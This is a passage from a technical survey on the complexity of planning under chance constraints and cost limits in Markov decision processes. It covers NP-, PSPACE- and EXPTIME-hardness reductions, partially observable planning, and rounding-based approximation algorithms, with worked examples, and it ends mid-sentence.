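Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, prove that computing a quantile of the total reward exactly is PP-hard for a fixed policy, even in a process with two states and one action. The $\tau$-quantile is the smallest $x$ such that the total is at most $x$ with probability at least $\tau$. Two states are enough because the state can serve as the coin and the rewards in their model may change from step to step. Computing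 the $\tau$-quantile also determines whether the total is at most a limit $W$ with probability at least $\tau$, since this holds exactly when the $\tau$-quantile is at most $W$.

With only one action, all policy classes contain the same single policy, so these results apply to deterministic and randomised policies, with or without memory. They also mean that a policy table for the cost-overrun problem is not easy to check, unlike one for unsafe states, so the problem may not be in NP.

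A planner can estimate a policy's failure probability by simulation. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whatever the size of the costs. The hard cases have failure probabilities extremely close to Δ. In the coin-flip example, one additional set changes the probability by only $2^{-n}$. Even if simulation is accurate enough to check each policy, choosing among exponentially many of them remains difficult.

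### A cost limit without any random events

The appendix to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* contains a reduction in which the process has no randomness. It concerns deterministic policies and discounted costs.

The run passes through states $1,\dots,n$ and then stays in a final state without further rewards or costs. In state $j$, skipping earns and costs nothing. Choosing item $j$ has the reward and cost

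$$r_j=\frac{v_j}{M_v\,\gamma^{\,j-1}},\qquad c_j=\frac{w_j}{M_w\,\gamma^{\,j-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The constants $M_v=\gamma^{-(n-1)}\max_j v_j$ and $M_w=\gamma^{-(n-1)}\max_j w_j$ keep all rewards and costs between 0 and 1. Later items have larger costs, which exactly offsets the discounting. The discounted total cost of a set $I$ is $w(I)/M_w$, and its discounted reward is $v(I)/M_v$.

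With the same three items and $\gamma=1/2$, the constant $M_w$ is 24. The costs at the three steps are 0.25, 0.42 and 0.83, and their discounted values are 6/24, 5/24 and 5/24. A limit of 10/24 therefore allows the same sets of items as the original weight limit of 10.

Every deterministic policy produces a single run with probability 1, so its failure probability is either 0 or 1. For any Δ between 0 and 1, the policy therefore satisfies the chance constraint exactly when the items it selects fit into the knapsack. The best deterministic policy thus solves the knapsack problem.

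This proof also contains powers, but they can be written with polynomially many digits. The largest exponent is $n-1$, so for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ the number of digits grows with the number of items. In Xu and Mannor's proof, the exponent was the weight, which can be exponentially large in its number of digits.

The paper includes the result because its learning guarantee assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem, and also assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states. The reduction shows that limiting the next states does not make such a planner easy to obtain, since each action in the reduction has exactly one next state.

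The paper states the result only for deterministic policies, but a small addition extends it to randomised policies that can remember what they have drawn. Let $K$ be the highest value of any set that fits into the knapsack. A randomised policy may exceed the limit with probability Δ. It does best by taking every item on those runs and the best fitting set on all the others, so apart from the factor $1/M_v$ its expected reward is

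$$(1-\Delta)K+\Delta\sum_j v_j .$$

With Δ = 0.1 and the three items, the optimal value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 17 = 10.7. We can compute $K=10$ from this value, so a fast planner for randomised policies would also solve the knapsack problem.

Randomising makes the problem easy in the branching construction but not in the chain. With one branch per item, an item's weight is its contribution to the overall failure probability, so taking the item half the time halves that contribution. In the chain, the weight is a cost within a single run, and each run either stays within the limit or exceeds it. Taking an item half the time does not reduce its weight on the runs that include it. A limit on the *expected* cost would again allow the planner to take a fraction of an item.

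### Finding any feasible policy

In both the branching construction and the discounted chain, the policy that skips everything is feasible, so those proofs show only that finding the best policy is hard. The repaired version of Xu and Mannor's reduction shows that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is hard.

With a single unsafe-state constraint, it is easy to decide whether a feasible policy exists, because the planner can find the safest policy by backward induction and check it against the bound. The safest policy can be deterministic and Markov, so allowing memory or randomisation cannot make an infeasible problem feasible. With several such constraints, this test no longer works, because the policy that is safest for one may be unsafe for another.

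The test still works if the planner has already fixed some actions of a deterministic Markov policy. Khonji describes the case of one fixed action in a footnote. The planner keeps that action and chooses the others to minimise the risk. If the minimum risk exceeds Δ, no feasible policy uses that action in that state at that step, so the planner can delete it. When searching for the best policy, the planner can use the same test to abandon a partial policy once no way of completing it keeps the risk within Δ.

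Khonji also expresses the requirement to reach a goal before the end of the run by counting every non-goal state as unsafe at the last step. A planner can then check in polynomial time whether some policy reaches the goal with, say, 90% probability, but finding the best deterministic policy that does so is NP-hard.

Deciding whether a policy can satisfy a chance constraint on cost overruns is hard only if several conditions hold, including randomness. Haase and Kiefer give the example of a journey from Copenhagen to Kyoto. If travel times are fixed, deciding whether some route takes less than 15 hours is a shortest-path problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even if the times have many digits. If connections can be late, it is much harder to decide whether some travel plan takes at most 15 hours with probability above 0.9.

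Another condition is that Δ is positive. If the cost must stay within the limit with certainty, the planner can minimise the worst possible total instead of a probability:

$$m_h(s)=0,\qquad m_k(s)=\min_{a\in A}\Big[c(s,a)+\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}m_{k+1}(s')\Big].$$

A feasible policy exists exactly when $m_0(s_0)\le d$. Backward induction on the original states computes $m_0(s_0)$, because the cost so far adds the same amount to every possible total and so does not change which action has the smallest worst case. Finding the best policy is still hard, since the reduction using the discounted chain also works with Δ = 0.

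The costs also have to be large, because Xu and Mannor's table of running totals solves the problem quickly when the costs are small whole numbers.

The distinction matters for a planner willing to accept less reward. Under an unsafe-state constraint, a planner who cannot find the best policy can always use the safest one instead. But finding any feasible policy at all is NP-hard under a cost limit with large numbers.

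### Complexity, memory and exact methods

The table covers problems with a single constraint, a horizon at most polynomial in the input size, and probabilities written as ordinary fractions. The memory column lists what the policy needs besides the state and the time step. The failure flag is necessary only if runs can return to safe states after a failure.

Finding the best deterministic *Markov* policy under an unsafe-state constraint is also NP-hard. When failure ends the run, a mixed integer program like the one Dolgov and Durfee use can find this policy exactly, though it may take exponential time.

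When policies must be deterministic and total cost has a limit, small costs make it easy to find a feasible policy but not an optimal one. Defining failure as entering an unsafe state is the special case where each cost is 0 or 1 and the limit is zero, so the branching construction applies even when costs are small.

| Failure | Policies | Finding any feasible policy | Finding the best policy | Memory needed | Exact method |
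|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe state | Randomised | Polynomial | Polynomial | Failure flag | Linear program |
| Unsafe state | Deterministic | Polynomial | NP-hard, even with two decisions | Failure flag and remaining risk budget | Backward induction over all useful budgets, exponential in the worst case |
| Cost overrun | Randomised | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial | Accumulated cost | Linear program over states and totals |
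| Cost overrun | Deterministic | NP-hard, but pseudo-polynomial | NP-hard, even with costs of 0 and 1 | Accumulated cost and remaining risk budget | Backward induction over totals and useful budgets, exponential in the worst case |

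## Harder variants: large costs, several constraints and partial observation

NP-hardness is only a lower bound, so an NP-hard problem may be much harder than the knapsack problem. Planning under cost limits with large numbers is one example. Extra constraints or a hidden state can also make planning harder.

Describing these problems requires two larger classes. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. In the sequence NP, PP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, each class contains the one before it. A PSPACE-hard problem is apparently intractable, while an EXPTIME-hard problem certainly is, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

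### Exact complexity with large costs

In Haase and Kiefer's cost problem, the total cost must meet a condition with a given probability. The condition can be a single limit, such as "at most 60", or a combination of limits, such as "exactly 60" (at least 60 and at most 60). Costs are non-negative whole numbers written in binary, and a run continues until it reaches a target state.

| Process | Single limit | Combined conditions |
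|---|---|---|
| No choices, no loops | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| No choices, loops | PP-hard, in PSPACE | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Choices, no loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Choices, loops | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | EXPTIME-complete |

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. It is difficult because repeated squaring produces numbers with exponentially many digits.

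A finite-horizon process has no loops once the time step is part of the state. Deciding whether some policy satisfies a chance constraint on cost overruns is therefore PSPACE-complete for a polynomial horizon, not just NP-hard.

Polynomial memory is enough because the algorithm can recompute each value $W_k(s,x)$ when it needs it, instead of storing a table of values for every state and running total. It only has to store the branch it is working on. With two actions, two outcomes per action and 40 steps, it may have to follow $4^{40}$ branches, about $10^{24}$, but it never has more than 40 unfinished calculations in memory.

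The proof of PSPACE-hardness starts from a game with a list of numbers and a target. Two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number to a total. The first player wins if the final total equals the target, and the second wins otherwise. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 5. The first player takes the 3, and the opponent then takes or skips the first 2. If the opponent skipped it, the first player takes the last 2, and otherwise skips it, so the total is always 5. A player who had to fix the last choice in advance could not guarantee this.

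If fair coin flips replace the opponent, every sequence of opposing moves still has a positive probability, so the planner wins with probability 1 only if its plan wins against every sequence. This is as hard as beating a perfect opponent. With 40 coin flips, a plan may need different replies to about a trillion sequences, so there may be no plan short enough for an algorithm to guess and check, as it could with a solution to a problem in NP.

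This proves hardness for an exact total. With only an upper limit, the planner could succeed by incurring no cost. Haase and Kiefer therefore give the planner a reason to incur costs. Each cost gives the run a small chance, proportional to that cost, of ending immediately. Ending this way is a success if the total is within the limit, while a run that reaches the last step always exceeds it. An extra cost at each step prevents the total from reaching the limit before the final choice. The planner does best by aiming for a total exactly equal to the limit on every run, which means winning the original game.

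The success probabilities in this construction are tiny, but adding a first step that sends some runs directly to success turns the question into one about a probability of 1/2.

When a process has loops, a run can last for exponentially many steps, so the recursive calculation may no longer fit in polynomial memory. The proof of EXPTIME-hardness uses a game in which two players move around a graph, adding numbers to a counter that one of them tries to bring to an exact value. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is equally hard with a single upper limit. Their method of rewarding expenditure does not carry over, because the probabilities of exponentially long runs are too small.

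The same results apply to a planner who wants to know the smallest budget that is enough with, say, 85% probability. A binary search finds this budget with polynomially many calls to an algorithm for the single-limit problem, and the single-limit problem also reduces to finding the smallest budget.

Haase and Kiefer also consider processes with both a cost and a utility. Deciding whether a policy can guarantee a utility of at least $U$ at a cost of at most $C$ is EXPTIME-complete. Requiring certainty makes it easy to find a feasible policy when there is a single cost over a finite horizon, but not when there are two totals and the process can loop.

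### Several probability bounds at once

A driver may want to arrive within 60 minutes on 95% of journeys and within 40 minutes on half of them, and may also want to limit fuel use separately. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* studies problems with several such requirements. It allows randomised policies, which are sometimes necessary to meet every requirement. Suppose one road meets only the first of two requirements, another meets only the second, and each requirement must hold half the time. The driver then has to choose each road with probability one half.

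The difficulty depends on how many different quantities are bounded. In the table, "one quantity" means several bounds on the same measure, such as time, and "several quantities" means bounds on different measures, such as time and fuel.

| Quantity measured over a run | Several bounds on one quantity | Bounds on several quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value reached | Polynomial | Polynomial in the process, exponential in the list of bounds; PSPACE-hard |
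| Highest value reached infinitely often | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Long-run average, judged by its recurring peaks | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Total non-negative cost until a target | Pseudo-polynomial for one target; PSPACE-hard | Polynomial in the process, exponential in the list of bounds; PSPACE-hard |

If the problem involves several quantities whose totals can rise as well as fall, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. With a finite horizon, the problem is decidable because a linear program over all possible histories can solve it, though perhaps slowly.

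A problem can be easy to solve even when its policies need infinite memory. Suppose a machine can make either of two products, and the average output of each must keep returning to nearly its maximum. The policy can alternate between the products, making each one for long enough to outweigh everything before it. These runs must keep getting longer, so no finite memory is enough. A polynomial-time algorithm can still decide whether a policy can meet such bounds.

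For the highest value reached, PSPACE-hardness comes from a problem about visiting several target sets. The proof encodes logical formulas made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The planner's choices and random transitions alternately set the variables to true or false, and each setting takes the run through a corresponding state. Each clause's target set contains the states that make it true. Some policy visits every target set with probability 1 exactly when the planner can make the whole formula true for every outcome of the random transitions.

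The memory requirement has a simpler proof. A run first goes left or right at random $k$ times, and the planner then makes $k$ left–right choices. Each random move is paired with one choice, and each pair has two target sets, one for left and one for right. The run must visit all $2k$ sets, so each choice must be the opposite of its random move. The policy therefore has to remember the entire random sequence, which takes $2^k$ memory states, or 1,024 for twenty target sets.

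Unsafe sets can require just as much memory if runs continue after a failure. Suppose each side of each random move has its own unsafe set, which the run enters when either the random move or the planner's corresponding later choice takes that side. Each set may be entered with probability at most 1/2, and the random moves alone reach that limit. The planner must therefore repeat every random move, so that its choices take the run only into sets it has already entered.

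*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* leaves the exact complexity of this avoidance problem open. The following reduction, which is not in the paper, shows that it is PSPACE-hard too. Each variable gets two unsafe sets, both with a bound of 1/2. The planner sees the result of a fair coin flip at the start, which determines which set in each pair means "true" and which means "false". When the planner or chance sets a variable, the run passes through the matching set. The planner then selects one part of each clause, and the run passes through the set for the value that makes that part true. For "not $x_2$", this is the "false" set of $x_2$.

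A run enters only one set from each pair if every part it selects is true, and both sets of some pair otherwise. For each pair, the two failure probabilities add up to 1 plus the probability of entering both sets, so the bounds hold only if every run selects only true parts. This is possible only if the planner can always make the formula true. Conversely, if the planner can always do this, using the same strategy whichever way the coin lands makes every failure probability exactly 1/2.

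A single bound on the probability of entering *any* of several unsafe sets needs only one failure flag, because the planner can treat their union as one unsafe set. Separate bounds on $q$ sets need one flag per set, which gives up to $2^q$ combinations. The linear program for randomised policies therefore stays polynomial in the size of the process but becomes exponential in $q$.

Nested sets are an exception. If a rover has separate bounds for slopes above 20, 25 and 30 degrees, it only has to remember the steepest slope so far. The problem can then be solved in polynomial time, and the memory grows linearly with the number of bounds. Polynomial time is also enough if every failure ends the run, because the final state then shows which sets the run entered.

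### Limits that must always hold

Some limits leave no room for a small probability of failure. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car that must not run out of fuel at any point on its route. The running total has to satisfy

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k}c(S_j,A_j)\le d\ \text{ for every } k<h\Big)=1.$$

Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a limit on the final total would not be enough. A planned refuelling stop could bring the total back within the limit even if the car would run out of fuel before reaching the petrol station.

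Policies that do not track the running total can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the first part of a journey uses either no fuel or a full tank, with equal probability. A detour then earns $x$ but needs a full tank. A policy that tracks fuel use takes the detour half the time and earns $x/2$ on average. A policy that does not track it can never take the detour, because the fuel might run out, so it earns nothing, however large $x$ is.

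With one such limit, finding the best policy is NP-hard, again because the knapsack problem reduces to it, but finding a feasible policy is easy. The planner can adapt the earlier recursion for the smallest worst-case total so that it tracks the highest running total instead of the final one.

With two limits, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists becomes hard. Suppose two lorries can each carry 15 tonnes, and the planner must assign loads of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 tonnes one at a time. The loads total 30 tonnes, so a feasible policy must fill both lorries exactly, for example with 8 + 7 on one and 6 + 5 + 4 on the other. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Feasibility is therefore hard even with one state, two actions and no random events.

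Accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easier. If the only reward is 1 at the last step, every feasible policy is optimal, so any algorithm that guarantees a feasible policy within some factor of the best has to solve the partition problem. The problem is easier if the limits can be slightly exceeded or the costs have few digits. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an efficient approximation for one constraint and suggests that efficient approximation may also be possible in some special cases with several constraints.

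Randomising does not help with limits that must hold with certainty. In the lorry example, it does not help with two chance constraints either if the permitted failure probabilities add up to less than 1. If no equal split exists, every run overloads at least one lorry, so the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1 under any policy.

If the limits apply only to each lorry's *expected* load, tossing a coin for each load meets them. Both lorries then have an expected load of exactly 15 tonnes, although one of them will often be overloaded. A deterministic policy still has to find an equal split.

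The same contrast arises with two unsafe sets. Suppose the run reaches one of $n$ states with equal probability. In state $i$, the planner must choose which of the two sets to risk entering, and the run enters the chosen set with probability $x_i/X$, where $X$ is the sum of the numbers $x_i$. If the probability of entering each set may be at most $1/(2n)$, a deterministic policy is feasible only if it splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums, while tossing a fair coin in every state satisfies both bounds. Finding any feasible deterministic policy is therefore NP-hard, whereas with one unsafe set the planner could always fall back on the safest deterministic policy.

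### When the number of constraints grows

Allowing a small violation can make the problem tractable when the number of constraints is fixed. McMahan proves that if the number of constraints grows with the input, even finding a policy that exceeds each bound by at most a given $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard.

The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a route through a graph can visit every node exactly once. Suppose a drone has to inspect 100 sites in 100 time steps, moving only along permitted connections. Each site has its own constraint requiring a visit. The drone has no time to visit any site twice, so satisfying all the constraints means finding a Hamiltonian path.

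Adding unreachable states makes the input larger without affecting the drone. The proof therefore still works when the number of constraints is only the cube root, or any other fixed root, of the number of states.

For deterministic policies, the probability of missing a site is either 0 or 1, so allowing an excess below 1 makes no difference. The result is weaker for randomised policies. If no Hamiltonian path exists, every run misses at least one site, so some site is missed with probability at least 1%. But a policy may be able to spread the misses evenly, missing each site on exactly 1% of runs. The construction therefore rules out an efficient method that guarantees an excess below 1%, but not one that allows 5%. It also cannot apply to randomised policies with limits on expected cost, because a linear program finds the best such policy for any number of constraints.

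### Planning without seeing the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the planner receives an observation that may not reveal the state. A rover might know that it is on sand without knowing how firm the sand is. Earlier observations can help identify the state, so the best policy may depend on the entire sequence of observations. With two possible observations and 30 steps, a table listing an action for every sequence of up to 30 observations has more than two billion entries.

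Partial observation makes planning hard even without a constraint. Lusena and colleagues show that, with non-negative rewards and a polynomial horizon, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best expected reward within a constant factor only if P = PSPACE. Their proof again uses a game against chance. It relies on a 1992 theorem by Shamir, which implies that deciding such games is PSPACE-hard even when the planner's best probability of winning is guaranteed to be either close to 1 or close to 0. An approximate answer is then enough to tell the two cases apart.

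A simpler construction uses a planner who observes nothing. The process selects one of the $m$ clauses of a logical formula uniformly at random, and the planner sets the variables one by one. The run succeeds if the selected clause is true. Because the planner does not know which clause was selected, success is certain only if the setting makes every clause true. If no setting does, the run fails with probability at least $1/m$.

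Repeating this test $m^2$ times and requiring success every time widens the gap. If the formula can be made true, the planner succeeds with probability 1. Otherwise, the probability of success is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

For ten clauses, this is less than 0.005%. Even a very rough estimate of the best success probability would therefore show whether the formula can be made true, which is NP-hard to decide.

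The construction applies directly to chance constraints if a failed test counts as entering an unsafe state. The lowest possible failure probability is then either 0 or nearly 1, and distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard. Backward induction on the original states can no longer find the safest policy, because the planner does not know which state the run is in. For a polynomial horizon, the problem remains NP-hard even if the policy may exceed the bound by a wide margin. For example, if Δ is 1%, it is NP-hard to find a policy that fails at most half the time, even on instances where some policy never fails. The approximation scheme by Khonji, Jasour and Williams avoids this obstacle by keeping the horizon constant.

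Finding a good policy remains hard when only simpler policies are allowed. Lusena and colleagues prove that when the action can depend only on the current observation, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that performs at least as well as the average of all such policies. They stress that these are worst-case results, and that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many individual problems.

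## Approximation algorithms and what each one gives up

The exact methods slow down when their tables have to hold too many different accumulated costs, risk budgets or reward targets. Approximation algorithms round these numbers to keep the tables small. If an algorithm rounds rewards, the policy may earn less reward, but the failure probability stays exact. Rounding risk budgets or costs keeps the reward, but the policy may exceed its limits.

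### A table of least risks

In the three-state example, taking the risk in state 1, 2 or 3 adds 20, 33.3 or 40 to the expected reward, and one, two or three thirtieths to the failure probability. Let $D_i(\ell)$ be the lowest failure probability at which a policy can earn at least $\ell$ from the first $i$ states. In state $i$, the planner either plays safe or accepts the risk $w_i$ for the reward $v_i$, so

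$$D_i(\ell)=\min\big\{D_{i-1}(\ell),\ D_{i-1}(\max(\ell-v_i,0))+w_i\big\}.$$

The table starts with $D_0(0)=0$ and $D_0(\ell)=\infty$ for every positive $\ell$. With $n$ states and unrounded rewards, it may need up to $2^n$ values of $\ell$. Rounding the three rewards down to multiples of 10 gives 20, 30 and 40, and leaves ten levels. The entries below are in thirtieths, and a dash marks a level that no policy can reach.

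| Reward of at least | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| States 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| All three states | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The bound Δ = 1/6 allows five thirtieths, and the highest level within it is 70. Tracing back the choices behind that entry gives the policy that takes the risk in states 2 and 3. Its true reward is 73.3, which is optimal.

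With a grid of 20, the rewards become 20, 20 and 40. Taking the risk in states 1 and 3 now appears to give as much reward as taking it in states 2 and 3, and it is less risky, so the planner chooses it and earns 60. The failure probability is 0.133, well within the bound. The risks in the table are exact sums, so a policy taken from it cannot break the bound, however coarse the grid is.

### Short horizons

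*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* extends this table from single choices to whole plans. It represents a plan as a tree whose nodes are sequences of actions and observations, each ending in an action. A node's reward is the expected reward of its last action times the probability of the observations before it. Its risk is defined similarly. Neither depends on the rest of the plan, so the plan's reward and risk are sums over its nodes.

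The planner may select at most one action after each observation, and may select a node only if the plan also contains the nodes before it. This makes the task a knapsack problem with a precedence rule. A plan may also stop early. The paper's example is an underwater glider, which can surface at any time. Without this option, a plan that uses up all its permitted risk on early rewards might have no acceptable way to continue.

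The algorithm goes through the tree branch by branch and fills in a table of least risks. If the tree has $n$ nodes and the largest reward of a node is $P$, it rounds every reward down to a multiple of

$$K=\frac{\varepsilon P}{n}.$$

Each node loses less than $K$ of reward, so a plan loses less than $nK=\varepsilon P$. If some feasible plan contains the node with reward $P$, the optimum is at least $P$, and the loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The planner can ensure this condition holds by first deleting every node whose own path exceeds the risk bound. There are about $n^2/\varepsilon$ reward levels, so the running time is of order $n^3/\varepsilon$ and the algorithm is an FPTAS for any fixed horizon.

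But $n$ grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and ten possible observations, the tree has 842 nodes for three decisions and 336,842 for five. The paper argues that short horizons are often realistic and gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which plan about ten seconds ahead. At one decision per second, the tree for ten seconds would have about 1.1 trillion nodes.

### Longer horizons and local transitions

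Khonji replaces the tree of histories with one row for each state and time step. An entry in the row gives the lowest execution risk at which a policy can earn at least $\ell$ from that state onward. If $U_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single action, the levels at step $k$ are multiples of

$$L_k=\frac{\varepsilon\,U_{\max}}{(h-k)(\ln h+1)}.$$

For ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a state has about 3,300 reward levels at the first decision and 33 at the last. To fill in a table entry, the planner chooses an action and a reward level for each possible next state. When there are many next states, this choice is itself a knapsack problem. Khonji solves it with a second table that adds one next state at a time and makes the grids finer to allow for the extra rounding.

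Rounding down at step $k$ loses less than $L_k$. Losses from later steps carry over as averages over the next states, so they do not grow on the way back to the start. The total loss is therefore at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}L_k=\frac{\varepsilon\,U_{\max}}{\ln h+1}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1h\Big)\le\varepsilon\,U_{\max}.$$

Khonji concludes that the policy earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the optimum by assuming that the optimum is at least $U_{\max}$. In a footnote, Khonji argues that an action with a larger reward than the optimum must be infeasible, so the planner can delete it. This is wrong when the run reaches that action's state with probability below 1. In the three-state example, the risky action in state 3 is feasible and earns 120, but the optimum is 73.3.

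The error can be large. Suppose one run in a thousand reaches a state where the only action safely earns 1,000. All other runs reach a state where one action safely earns nothing and another earns 5 with a failure probability of 0.001. With Δ = 0.01, the best policy always chooses the action that earns 5, for an average of about 6 across all runs. But with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two steps, the grid spacing at the last decision is 59, so the 5 rounds down to zero and the planner chooses the safe action instead. The resulting policy earns an average of 1, which is 83% below the optimum rather than the promised maximum of 10%.

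Khonji's argument proves only that the loss is at most $\varepsilon U_{\max}$. When only one path leads to each state, the planner can restore the original guarantee if, before rounding, it multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it, as the algorithm for short horizons does.

Khonji requires local transitions, meaning that each state overlaps with at most a constant number of others. Two states at the same time step overlap if runs from both can end in the same final state. If no states overlap, the process is a tree and each row of the table belongs to a single predecessor.

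Overlaps are a problem because Khonji looks for a Markov policy. In the left–right example, the planner would like to use one entry from the row for $m$ after going left and another after going right, but a Markov policy has to use the same entry in both cases. Khonji therefore groups overlapping states into clusters and chooses reward levels for a whole cluster at once. The table grows exponentially with the size of the cluster.

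Many ordinary problems fail this condition, including the rover on a grid that Khonji gives as an application. Suppose the rover can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, for 20 steps. Halfway through, it may be on any of 221 squares, and from any two of them it can still reach the same final square. All 221 states therefore belong to one cluster, and with just ten reward levels per state, the table would need $10^{221}$ entries.

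The condition also seems too weak for the proof. Suppose a run lands on one of $n$ squares in a corridor and can then stay or move one square to the right. Each square overlaps only with its two neighbours, so the condition holds. But these overlaps form a chain along the whole corridor, so any division into small clusters separates two squares that overlap. The guarantee therefore needs clusters that are small and don't overlap with each other.

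### Letting the policy remember its reward target

An approximation algorithm does not need locality if its policy keeps track of the reward it still has to earn, as in the reversed version of the budget construction. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* uses these reward targets to give an FPTAS that places no restrictions on the transitions. The resulting policy is deterministic, and its expected cost does not exceed the limit.

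The paper says its method cannot handle chance constraints, but the hardness result it cites, by Xu and Mannor, is about cost overruns. When failure means entering an unsafe state, the method does apply, because adding a failure flag to the state turns the failure probability into an expected cost. A planner can therefore find a nearly optimal deterministic policy with an exact risk bound in polynomial time, as long as the policy may use its reward target as memory.

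The algorithm rounds targets down, and rounds again whenever it adds the contribution of another next state. With a fixed grid, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$. With a geometric grid, where each level is a fixed percentage above the one before, the policy earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the optimum, but rewards must be non-negative. The geometric grid avoids the problem in Khonji's proof because each state loses only a small fraction of its own reward, however rarely a run reaches it. It also handles very large rewards, since the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest values.

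The running time with a fixed grid is of order $H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $H$ is the horizon, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. A problem with ten steps, 100 states, two actions, a largest reward of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes about $2\times10^{20}$ operations.

Memory also makes approximation easier in a related problem. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit the expected discounted cost remaining after every history that can occur. They prove that finding a policy based only on the current state is NP-hard, even if the policy may miss both the optimal reward and the limits by some constant amount. If the policy can use memory, their polynomial-time algorithm finds one that comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most any chosen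 $\delta$.

In Gan and Mandal's example, a run starts in one of two states and then reaches a third, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The cost limit is 0 after the first starting state and 1 after the second. A policy without memory has to give up the reward on every run, while a policy with memory gives it up only after the first starting state. Gan and Mandal avoid writing out a table of histories by keeping track of two targets, one for reward and one for cost. At each step, a short procedure uses the current targets to compute the action probabilities and the next targets. Their algorithm does not solve the chance-constrained problem, because their limits apply separately after each history instead of to the run as a whole.

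### Rounding the risk budget

McMahan instead rounds the remaining risk budget. The approximate version of his budget construction rounds each budget up to a multiple of a grid width $\ell$. The planner still chooses the budgets one next state at a time, but rounds the running sum up after each addition. Rounding only at the start would not be enough, because multiplying budgets by transition probabilities produces values between the grid points.

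Rounding up can make an affordable choice look too expensive. With $S$ next states, it adds at most $\ell$ for each of the $S$ running sums and another $\ell$ for the budgets themselves. With a current budget of $b$, the algorithm therefore accepts a choice if the rounded total, including the immediate risk, is at most

$$b+\ell(S+1).$$

Every choice that was affordable before rounding is still allowed, so the computed policy earns at least as much as the true optimum. In return, the policy may exceed its budget by $\ell(S+1)$ at each of the $H$ steps. Rounding the starting budget Δ up adds at most another $\ell$. The planner can keep the total excess within $\varepsilon$ by choosing

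$$\ell=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(S+1)H}.$$

In the three-state example, suppose $\varepsilon=0.09$. With two steps and three possible next states, the grid width is 0.01 and the allowance at each step is 0.04. The risky action in state 1 fails with probability 0.1, but the allowance reduces the budget it needs to 0.06. In states 2 and 3, the risky action needs budgets of 0.16 and 0.26. Weighting these budgets by 1/3 and rounding up after each addition gives running sums of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.17. The starting budget of 1/6 also rounds up to 0.17, so the planner can take all three risks.

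This policy earns 93.3, compared with 73.3 for the best policy that satisfies the bound, but it fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.167. Any $\varepsilon$ below 1/30 would rule it out, leaving the true optimum as the only policy that earns at least 73.3.

For a cost limit $d$, the algorithm also has to round the accumulated cost. Its guarantee for a chance constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\ge V^*,\qquad \Pr(\text{total cost}>d+\varepsilon)\le\Delta+\varepsilon,$$

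where $V^*$ is the best expected reward under the original limits. For the driver with 60 minutes, Δ = 5% and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the policy takes longer than 60.01 minutes with probability at most 6%. There is no need for the same $\varepsilon$ to apply to minutes and to probability, since the planner could use a separate grid for each. If no policy satisfies the original limits, the algorithm either reports this or returns a policy that satisfies the looser ones.

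The algorithm can combine several constraints of different types, as long as their number is fixed. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must limit its expected carbon dioxide emissions and must keep the probability of excessive wear low. He also extends the method to continuous states for limits on expected cost and limits that must always hold, but he does not list chance constraints among the results for this case. The proof requires costs to change gradually with the state, but a run switches abruptly from success to failure when its cost crosses the limit.

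### Polynomial but far from usable

For $m$ constraints, the running time in McMahan's theorem is of order

$$\frac{H^{6m+1}\,S^{4m+2}\,A\,(c_{\max}-c_{\min})^{3m}}{\varepsilon^{3m}},$$

where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest costs. A single constraint gives $H^7S^6A/\varepsilon^3$ when costs lie between 0 and 1. For a rover on a 10 × 10 grid with ten steps, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is

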